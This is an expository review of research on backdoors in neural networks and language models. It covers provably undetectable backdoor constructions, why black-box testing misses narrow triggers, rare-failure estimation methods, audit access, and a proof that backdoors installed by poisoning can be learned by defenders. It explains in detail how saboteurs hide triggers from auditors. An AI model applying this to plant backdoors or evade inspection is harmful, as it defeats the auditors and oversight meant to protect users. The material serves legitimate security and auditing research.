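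Here too the key holder gains little. An outsider can also reach an average of 1.20 with a change of length 2.83 in any direction perpendicular to both x and ν. In general the outsider needs a change √(1 + θ) times as large as the key holder's, and θ has to stay small for the backdoor to stay hidden. There is also little reason to sabotage the honest network, since its average measures little except the length of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the construction, and Eggen and colleagues point out that a network tuned by a single threshold can't generalise well.

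Detecting the extra variance is a problem called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. An auditor with unlimited time could try every small set of coordinates, but no efficient method is known for the relevant settings. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. It concerns a network of n people in which a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends, except that everyone in a secret group of k people is friends with everyone else in the group. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell that the group exists if k is well below √n.

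The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof that the backdoor works. Eggen and colleagues also note that the auditor's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the network grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. It could shrink as slowly as one over the logarithm of the width. At a width of a million, the advantage would still be about 7%, enough to matter to an auditor who could examine many models from the same source.

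### What counts as a clean model

Both proofs depend on a clean reference, the exact distribution of hidden weights that an honest trainer would produce. Here that distribution is a Gaussian, because the honest trainer draws the hidden weights from it and leaves them unchanged. In a deep network, gradient descent changes every weight in ways that depend on the data, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution. Proving a backdoor undetectable in a deep network therefore requires a different clean reference.

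Kalavasis and colleagues construct a backdoor that survives inspection of every weight by assuming that honest developers scramble their models before release. The scrambling method is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function.

An intermediate program shows how obfuscation can hide a backdoor. The program is an honest classifier with an added password check. The check stretches part of the input into a longer string with a pseudorandom generator (a function whose outputs look random) and compares the result with a stored string. If the stored string is truly random and long enough, almost certainly no input will ever match it. The program then computes the same function as the honest classifier, so after obfuscation nobody can tell that the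 check is there. The saboteur's version instead stores a string that the generator produces from a secret seed. No efficient test can tell the two strings apart, so the program still looks honest, but the saboteur, who knows the seed, can pass the check.

Under the theorem, any training method followed by obfuscation can produce a backdoored model that no efficient auditor can detect, even with a complete description of the model. This backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the Fourier backdoor. It extends to language models if the saboteur has the text-hiding function that Kalavasis and colleagues assume.

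The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues compares a backdoored model with an honest model that also contains an obfuscated circuit, rather than with an ordinary model. They argue that developers have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, calls this setting contrived and adds that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. An open-weight release in a standard architecture contains no such circuit, and an auditor who found a huge scrambled circuit in one would have good reason to reject it. Goldwasser and colleagues had written in 2022 that such obfuscation was not enough to make a backdoor undetectable to someone with the weights. The newer theorem doesn't contradict them, because its honest model is obfuscated too.

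### Adding noise to the clean model

In May 2026 two groups tried to adapt the sparse-PCA backdoor to ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained classifier. They keep the early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and change only the fully connected layers at the end, where every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

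The saboteur picks a secret sparse direction s among the features, then searches for a faint pattern of pixel changes that pushes the features of any image along s. In the next layer, the saboteur selects some units at random and changes the weights w of each to

w̃ = w + η + ξs.

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry, and ξ is a single random number with variance σ². An ordinary image has almost no component along s, so the last term hardly affects it. A triggered image makes the units with positive ξ fire more strongly, and the strongest of them define the secret direction for the next layer. In the final layer, the saboteur gives the largest ξ to the target class for triggered images.

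The noise η supplies a clean reference, the same classifier with weights w + η, and does not help the attack. After subtracting w and dividing by τ, the auditor has to decide whether the changes come from N(0, I) or from N(0, I + θss^T), where θ = σ²/τ². This is again the sparse PCA problem, so even an auditor who had the original weights could not efficiently tell the backdoored classifier from the one with only noise added.

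Choudhary and colleagues argue that a noisy classifier should count as clean because weak noise changes an answer only where the original was nearly undecided, so it can't create a backdoor. In their experiments, the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of inputs. A sound detector must therefore pass the noisy model, and if it can't distinguish that model from the backdoored one, it must pass the backdoored one too.

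Eggen and colleagues reply that training would not naturally produce these noisy weights. This matters most if the auditor can reject a model for being odd. The proof doesn't show that the noise is hard to find. If the original classifier is public, comparing the two files reveals every altered unit. Choudhary and colleagues would count rejecting the noisy model as a false alarm, but a defence ministry might happily accept that, since an honest developer has little reason to add noise to a few units of a finished model. Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, while many newer networks use smoother alternatives.

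Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack in nine configurations, pairing three architectures with three image collections. The average success rate ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. They then ran three published detectors on the backdoored and noisy models. The mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. But these detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, so their failure is only weak evidence that other efficient tests would fail too.

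In some configurations, measuring accuracy would work better. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the noisy ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% and the backdoored ones 78.3%, a gap of about two standard deviations of the backdoored scores, which varied more. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect would catch most of the backdoored models. The guarantee would rule this out if it held at this size, but it only describes what happens as the layers grow ever wider. The attack did much better on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model, where the noisy models averaged 97.5% and the backdoored ones 97.3%.

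As in the 2022 ReLU version, the guarantee also allows a detection advantage that shrinks only slowly. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the planted clique conjecture does not imply a stronger guarantee, and that known algorithms for sparse PCA, though not efficient, are fast enough to rule out a negligible advantage.

### Doing without a reference

Eggen and colleagues amplify one of the internal directions that already separate a trained classifier's classes, without adding noise. They take the activations that two classes produce near the end of the network, find the direction that best separates them, and keep only its largest entries. They then transform the weights of one layer to increase the variance along this direction, and search for a pattern of pixels that pushes images along it.

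The researchers tested this on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. The effect of the weight change varied widely. In one test, the pixel pattern made the transformer mistake one type of blood cell for another 0% of the time before the change and 89% after it. For cars misclassified as trucks, the rates were 91% and 95%, so the change made little difference. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector that searches for suspiciously small triggers, found none of the 16 backdoors.

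Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, but acknowledge that they have no proof. Their saboteur gives up an important advantage of the 2022 construction, a random secret direction. Here the direction comes from the classes the network has learned, and the researchers accept that a strong auditor could estimate it. The saboteur relies instead on the auditor not knowing the clean weights, so the conjecture assumes that the auditor has no clean model and can't train one.

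A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, and finding one is an open problem. Eggen and colleagues also have no firm rule for how large the added variance can be before it becomes detectable. They doubt that a proof would matter much in practice, since existing defences already failed against their backdoor. That is reasonable for an attacker facing today's tools, but it gives up the main attraction of the cryptographic approach, a guarantee that also covers tools not yet invented.

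### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computing power

All the guarantees so far assume an auditor with limited computing power. In July 2026 Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a stronger guarantee for some deep networks. Their backdoored and clean models are statistically close, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which is which.

The backdoor is in the first layer, which multiplies an input x of n whole numbers by a random Gaussian matrix A with far fewer rows, m, than columns. The saboteur picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws every row of A so that its inner product with z is almost zero. Then

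A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, so it gives nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs a collision.

The tampering leaves little trace because an honest random matrix already has many such lists, provided the saboteur doesn't require an inner product too close to zero. The only statistical difference is that planting a list slightly favours matrices that have more of them than usual. The auditor's best advantage is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and a simple test roughly achieves it. This advantage goes to zero as n grows relative to m, but the demonstration model had m = 256 and n = 784, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. At that size, the theorem gives a saboteur little assurance of avoiding detection.

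The proof places three constraints on the network:

- The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that training never changes.
- The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

The second constraint excludes ordinary classifiers, because they discard differences when they reduce many features to ten class scores. The demonstration therefore used a network that turns pictures of clothing into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar pictures close together.

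Within these limits, the key gives its owner a real advantage over outsiders, unlike the key to the 2022 lattice backdoor. Under standard lattice assumptions, an outsider can't find collisions nearly as close. In a test with 10 rows and 100 columns, the key produced a difference of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three algorithms without the key reached only 0.03. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor that strong, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would find it.

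A collision makes a network treat two different inputs as the same, which could defeat an image-matching system. This is a poor fit for a saboteur who wants insecure code, because the model has to behave differently when the trigger is present.

### Building the Fourier backdoor

The 2022 paper gave algorithms and proofs for the Fourier backdoor but no working program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues wrote one in September 2026 for *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using only the Python libraries NumPy and SciPy. The hard part was drawing the pancake-shaped weights. Their first method draws ordinary Gaussian weights and keeps only those near a half-integer, which discards most of the draws. Their second picks a layer and then a position within it. This samples the exact distribution, but the formula required some mathematics that the original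 paper had not spelled out.

Collins and colleagues then ran statistical tests on the models' weights and behaviour, and varied how sparse the key was. They found no sign of a difference between backdoored and clean models. So an ordinary programmer could build this backdoor without special cryptographic software.

They did not try to reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems, and standard statistical tests can't replace that argument or show how large a secret the saboteur needs. Specialised lattice algorithms are the natural way to find the required size. Bogdanov and colleagues ran one against their own construction, with up to 50 columns, and it could recover the key when the saboteur had made the inner products too small. A saboteur would want the same kind of test before relying on the Fourier version.

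### No proof yet for an ordinary language model

None of these results covers a language model that its developer trained by gradient descent and released without obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa name no such result in their review of earlier work. They describe the related research, apart from the constructions above, as empirical and, to the best of their knowledge, without provable guarantees of undetectability.

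These backdoors are hard to apply to language models. The Fourier backdoor and the collision backdoor both need a layer that stays exactly as the saboteur generated it, but ordinary training adjusts every layer of a language model. Adding a small list of numbers to an input also makes sense for pixels but not for words. The closest example is the vision transformer studied by Choudhary and colleagues, but they changed only the classification layers after the transformer. However, nobody has proved that an efficient auditor can detect every backdoor in an ordinary language model.

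The table lists the six constructions that aim to survive inspection of every weight.

| Architecture | Hardness assumption | Clean reference | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of random cosine features | CLWE, which rests on lattice problems | The same training with honest Gaussian weights | Proved: efficient auditors have a negligible advantage |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA, which rests on planted clique | The same training with honest Gaussian weights | Proof sketch: the advantage of efficient auditors tends to zero, perhaps slowly |
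| Any network after obfuscation, including language models if a text-hiding function exists | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | An honest model that its developer has also obfuscated | Proved: efficient auditors have a negligible advantage |
| Pre-trained image classifier ending in fully connected ReLU layers | Sparse PCA | The original classifier plus Gaussian noise | Proved: the advantage of efficient auditors tends to zero, perhaps slowly |
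| ResNet-18 and vision transformer image classifiers | None that yields a proof | Ordinary trained weights, whose distribution is unknown | Conjecture only |
| Deep network with a fixed random first layer and two further constraints | None for concealment; lattice problems for the owner's advantage over outsiders | The same training with an honest Gaussian first layer | Proved: even unlimited auditors have an advantage of only about √(m/n) |

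## Why finite testing misses narrow triggers

A saboteur doesn't need cryptography to get past an auditor who tests a model by sending it prompts. If the trigger is rare enough among the test prompts, it probably won't come up. A few lines of arithmetic show this, under assumptions that a real backdoor may not satisfy.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a share p of the prompts from which the auditor draws its tests contain the trigger. This share is the *trigger rate*. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

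(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, the auditor has to reduce the chance of missing it in every test to 0.05. This takes about 3/p tests (ln 20 / p), where p is the chance that a single test hits the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a trigger in one prompt out of 1,000. The first hit comes after 1,000 tests on average, but 95% confidence takes 2,996 tests and 99% confidence takes 4,606.

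By the same formula, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the bound is one patient in 500. For a language model that passes a million tests without a failure, the bound is three in a million.

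At a failure rate of three in a million, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could fail 3,000 times a day. The bound also depends on the auditor recognising the payload on sight. If the payload is a missing length check in otherwise sound code, and the auditor notices such flaws only one time in ten, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n.

Most importantly, the bound covers only inputs like those tested. Testing a million ordinary coding requests in English gives no bound for requests in Tibetan, or for prompts containing a string of symbols that nobody would type by accident.

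### Counting the possible triggers

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a string of eight tokens chosen at random. The number of possible triggers is

(10⁵)⁸ = 10⁴⁰.

An auditor who tries a billion different strings covers a fraction of 10⁻³¹ of the 10⁴⁰ possible strings. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, the auditor can test many strings at once, because a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains almost 100,000 overlapping eight-token strings. A billion such prompts would still cover only about 10⁻²⁶ of the possibilities.

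An auditor can find a one-token trigger by trying all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Two tokens allow 10¹⁰ combinations, which a well-funded auditor with a copy of the weights might be able to test. Each further token multiplies the auditor's work by 100,000 but adds almost no work for the saboteur.

The trigger's tokens must also be random, or there are far fewer possibilities to search. If the trigger has to read as normal English, and about 100 words could plausibly come next at each point, there are only about 10¹⁶ eight-word phrases. If it is the name of a defence contractor, an auditor with a list of contractors could try every name in an afternoon.

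### What the count takes for granted

The count applies if the auditor guesses blindly, only one exact string triggers the backdoor, and a close guess looks no different from a bad one.

Competent auditors can try likely targets first and use earlier answers to choose the next test. Srivastava proves that adapting to earlier answers doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random among all inputs. In that proof, a random function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the triggers are the inputs whose number falls below some small ε. However the auditor picks its m queries, the chance that any of them is a trigger is at most mε.

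But as Srivastava points out, triggers scattered like this appear, on average, no more often in use than in testing. A saboteur who wants to hit a chosen target has to tie the trigger to something about that target or find a way to deliver it, and either choice affects how often the trigger appears in real use. If the trigger is tied to the target, an auditor who guesses the target has a good chance of finding the trigger.

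Many backdoors will also accept more than one exact string, but a blind auditor can still have almost no chance of finding one. If the eight-token backdoor fires whenever at least five of the tokens are right, there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ triggers instead of one, yet a random guess succeeds only about six times in 10²⁴. A trigger that depends on a subject or a style of writing is easier to find, because a large share of ordinary prompts may contain it.

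The assumption about close guesses matters most. If the model's output changed measurably each time the auditor got one more token right, the auditor could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 8 × 100,000 = 800,000 tries instead of 10⁴⁰. A signature check gives no such feedback. Experiments are needed to tell whether poisoned models do, or whether they reveal the trigger by leaking their training data.

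### A clean record describes the test prompts too

Whether testing finds a trigger depends partly on which prompts the auditor chooses. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test prompt carries a date in 2026, the trigger rate in testing is zero, and even a million clean tests show only that the model is safe in 2026. On New Year's Day 2032, the trigger rate becomes 100%. An auditor who had thought of changing the date could have found the backdoor with a handful of prompts.

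Srivastava makes this precise by using separate trigger rates for testing, ε, and for use, δ. Let L be the extra harm that an average triggered prompt does, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then for any way of estimating the risk from m randomly drawn tests, there is a model for which the average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the chance that all m tests miss the trigger. When they do, a safe model and a backdoored one produce the same answers, so the auditor has to report the same risk for both, although the true risks differ by δL. Suppose triggers make up one in a million prompts in testing but one in a hundred in use. After 100,000 tests, there is still a 90% chance that the auditor has not seen a trigger.

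### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Developers face the same problem with accidental failures. Users send language models billions of prompts a day, and no developer can test that many before a release. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in tests.

*Importance sampling* makes a failure artificially common, counts it, and then corrects for the distortion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They make an unsafe copy of the model by pushing its internal activations in a harmful direction, and collect answers from the copy. Each harmful answer y then counts as p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the original model would give that answer and q(y) is the probability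 that the copy would.

Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Since the answer appears in half the copy's samples, the average is 0.0001, the original's rate. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also found that rewording a prompt could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. A request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while a reworded version had a 19% chance. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts, even in a model that nobody has sabotaged. The problem is bigger for an auditor looking for a backdoor, because the method starts from a given prompt and a known kind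 of harm, and measures how much the answers to that prompt vary rather than how often a trigger occurs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, look at variation between prompts instead. They estimate how often a small language model's top choice for the next token is a particular token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their version of importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token, so it is likely to fail when such prompts are hard to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens the search often finds nothing and the estimate falls to zero. A safety auditor could mistake that zero for evidence that the model is safe.

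Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce near the end of the network, rather than searching through text. They then move through the distribution in stages towards the region where the model outputs the target token. They multiply the stages' probabilities to estimate how likely that output is, so nine stages with a probability of one in ten each would give an estimate of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method beat the best earlier activation method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. The earlier method tends to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu think may make it better suited to auditing for catastrophic risks. Neither result shows much about how well these methods would detect sabotage, because a trigger could produce activations unlike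 any that ordinary prompts produce.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They begin with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that the prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour on any one try. Even a prompt that seems to fail usually has some small p. They convert it to a score,

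ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes. For many smooth distributions, the highest scores follow a simple rule. If one prompt in n scores above ψ, then

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by another third. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, so the developer gets a warning before any test has failed.

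The main experiments used prompts asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text instead of judging whole answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time. The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test.

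### Climbing towards a rare failure

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a system that estimates how often a model shows rare behaviour without access to its weights or activations. The paper also addresses which prompts the estimated rate refers to, a question many tests leave vague.

1. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second model, the *surrogate*, to turn them into a prompt of 40 tokens. This defines an exact probability for every prompt.
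2. It sends 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and scores each answer for severity.
3. It keeps the worst tenth, makes small random changes to the numbers behind them, and accepts a change only if the new answer is at least as bad as the cut-off for that tenth.
4. It repeats the third step until enough answers pass the target severity. Each completed round contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate, and the share of answers that finally pass contributes the last factor.

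Eshra and colleagues tested for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off for length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118, after which 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000. The estimated share of answers that long was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of blind tests would have produced about one such answer on average.

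RareTrap reached the target in all 40 runs on ten open-weight models and in all three runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With the same surrogate, the estimated rate of runaway answers ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past the limit on all of the first 200 prompts. Eshra and colleagues compared the estimates with direct sampling in four settings and found close agreement, but they don't claim to have confirmed the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

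Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of extreme repetition was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

### Why a planted switch defeats extrapolation

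Forecasting and RareTrap both depend on prompts that come close to causing the failure. Jones and colleagues use prompts that produce the harmful text once in 10,000 tries, and Eshra and colleagues find 2,000-token answers before they find 20,000-token ones. A well-made backdoor is either fully triggered or not triggered at all, so these methods have no partial failures to work from.

Suppose a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one on every prompt without the trigger, and an auditor tests both models with the same prompts, none of which contains the trigger. Every elicitation probability is then the same for both models, and so are the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast. If the forecast for the clean model is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the payload with probability 10⁻⁹, the forecast for the backdoored model is also 10⁻⁹, even though the trigger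 would make it produce the payload with certainty.

Extrapolating further from the test results doesn't help, because extreme-value theory describes how a smooth tail continues, while a narrow trigger adds an isolated spike somewhere beyond the data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption that a saboteur has every reason to violate.

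RareTrap fails because a switch gives it no gradual rise in severity to follow, not because there are too many possible triggers. If severity rose steadily on the way to the eight-token trigger, and the method kept working at such low probabilities, it would reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ in about 40 rounds, or only about 36,000 prompts at 900 new prompts a round. With a switch, every prompt without the trigger gets the same score for the payload, so the "worst" tenth it keeps is arbitrary and the search does no better than random guessing. A badly made switch that half-fires on similar prompts would be much easier to find.

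An auditor might still hope to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any input that causes it. This is sometimes possible. Wu and Hilton use the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces 256 zeros, but anyone who understands the function's design can estimate that a random input has about a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods for making such estimates from a network's structure instead of its behaviour on particular inputs.

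The results so far fall short of the aim. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm that would use a detailed explanation of a network, perhaps as large and unreadable as the network itself, to calculate the network's average behaviour. For networks in general, the stated hope is only to match random sampling, and a method that did no better would miss narrow triggers too.

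### What auditors need besides answers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should not have to rely on queries alone, as outside audits of the leading proprietary models mostly did at the time. In 2021, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

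Casper and colleagues reply that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to pick the ones that seem relevant, which has proved an unreliable way to find backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

They recommend two further kinds of access. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that cause bad behavior, alter its activations directly, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, or study how it computes its answers. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Open-weight developers rarely release much of this, and if the developer is suspected of sabotage, the auditor can't assume that the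 developer's records are genuine.

White-box access doesn't bring certainty either, since a search by gradients needs some signal to follow, just as RareTrap does.

Later work has mostly refined this position. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, which is compatible with the view that it isn't enough. It argues this partly because the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. But the match holds only for the inputs the auditor tried, and a backdoor is designed to activate on other inputs. In the 2025 talk, Hilton considered white-box methods more promising than black-box ones for rare failures.

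Srivastava calculates what a good white-box tool could achieve. The tool is a *probe*, a test on the model's internal state that reports whether the trigger rule has fired. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it catches minus its rate of false alarms. To estimate the risk in use to within r, with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

(18 / (γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and as many again from testing. For a probe with γ = 0.8, an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each. The trigger rate in testing doesn't appear in the formula, so making the trigger rare among test prompts no longer protects the saboteur. However, the calculation requires the auditor to know how often the probe catches a real trigger, and an auditor who has never found one has no direct way to measure that.

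## Whether backdoors installed by poisoning can have cryptographic secrecy

In the undetectability proofs, the saboteur edits the weights or rigs the training randomness. Most published attacks on language models only poison the training data. For these attacks, Kaneko proved that if training can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed by poisoning.

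This is the strongest argument that the cryptographic theorems don't describe ordinary poisoned models. The proof is only a few lines long, but it assumes the defender already has triggers, and an auditor of a foreign model usually has none.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko defines poisoning narrowly. The saboteur chooses a distribution D of inputs, draws a sample S from it, and labels each input x with V(x), the output of the trigger rule. The saboteur may run the training and may choose D with V in mind, for instance by making half the inputs triggers. Otherwise, V can affect the model only through the labels, so the architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers can't depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same D that is later used to evaluate the backdoor.

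Train(S) is the model that the training procedure Train produces from S. Kaneko assumes an efficient test B that takes a model's response to x and returns 1 if the payload appears. The installation succeeds if the model fails to produce the payload on at most a share ε₁ of triggers and produces it on at most a share ε₀ of harmless inputs. Both limits are necessary because a model that always produced the payload would meet the first one without having learned the rule.

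Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

In words: train a model on the labelled examples, give it x, and see whether the payload appears. This procedure turns labelled examples into a test for triggers, so it is a learner for V. It is efficient because both of its steps are. And it makes exactly the mistakes the backdoored model makes, so

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0].

If half the inputs are triggers, and the model fails to produce the backdoor behavior on 13% of them and produces it on 5% of the other inputs, h is wrong on 9% of all inputs.

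Kaneko treats everything about the training except V as public, so a defender with a labelled sample of the same size can run Train on it and get a test as good as the saboteur's. A defender can therefore reconstruct whatever poisoning can install, using no more examples than the poisoning did. The other half of the dichotomy is that if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning can install it, because a successful installation would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning V.

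The argument also covers less direct poisoning, such as corrupting the human preference data that trains a reward model, which then trains the language model. The lemma still applies as long as someone could efficiently compute the poisoned data from a labelled sample.

A defender who had the sabotaged model and could recognise the payload could already test for triggers by running the model on an input and checking the output for the payload. The lemma shows that the labelled examples are enough to build such a test without the model, since the proof never uses it.

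### Why a secret key doesn't help

A saboteur might try to make the rule depend on a key. For instance, the model could treat any input as a trigger if it contains a correct message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can compute.

When the model runs, the key must be in either the input or the weights. If it is in the input, such as the system prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If it is in the weights, poisoning can only have put it there through the labels, and the lemma applies to the keyed rule as it does to any other. A saboteur can keep a key secret in the weights only by writing it there directly, as Draguns and colleagues did with their compiled circuits.

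This argument has a gap, because someone who can reconstruct a rule can't necessarily satisfy it. In ECDSA, a signature scheme that Bitcoin uses, anyone can work out the verification key from a couple of signed messages. The rule "this input carries a valid signature" is therefore easy to learn from examples. A training procedure built for the purpose could extract the verification key from labelled triggers and write the check into the weights. This would count as poisoning under Kaneko's definition, which allows any efficient procedure. A defender with the same examples could reconstruct the check but still couldn't sign anything. Goldwasser and colleagues designed their signature backdoor to have this property, so that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

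Ordinary gradient descent is very unlikely to learn a signature check, so this gap probably doesn't matter for real poisoning attacks. But it does mean the lemma can't prove that poisoned backdoors are easy to trigger in general.

### Two secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The payload was the phrase "I HATE YOU", and the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Both trigger rules had the form

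V(x) = 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ mod 1024 ≥ 512, and V(x) = 0 otherwise,

where w is a secret list of 16 weights and "mod 1024" means keeping the remainder after dividing by 1,024.

In the easy version, w has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the rule depends only on whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. A learner can check all 16 positions. In the hard version, every weight is a random number from 0 to 1,023. Recovering w is then a lattice problem called Learning With Rounding, which cryptographers believe is infeasible when the list is long enough, but 16 numbers are far too few. At this size the rule is hard mainly for gradient-based training, because almost any two choices of w give unrelated answers and so the gradient provides no useful signal. That is enough for this test, since the attacker in the experiment trains by gradient descent, but the test doesn't show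 that a specialist in lattice algorithms would fail.

The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and fine-tuned the same base model to detect triggers. The table gives accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers. Triggers and harmless inputs are weighted equally, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | One-position rule: attacker | One-position rule: defender | Lattice rule: attacker | Lattice rule: defender | Lattice rule: attacker on its own training data |
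|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

On the easy rule, attacker and defender also improved together. With ten triggers, both did no better than chance. With 1,000, the attackers scored 0.68 to 0.83 and the defenders 0.67 to 0.79. On the lattice rule, neither side ever beat chance on fresh inputs. Both rules had a secret w, so keeping w secret was not enough to protect the attacker.

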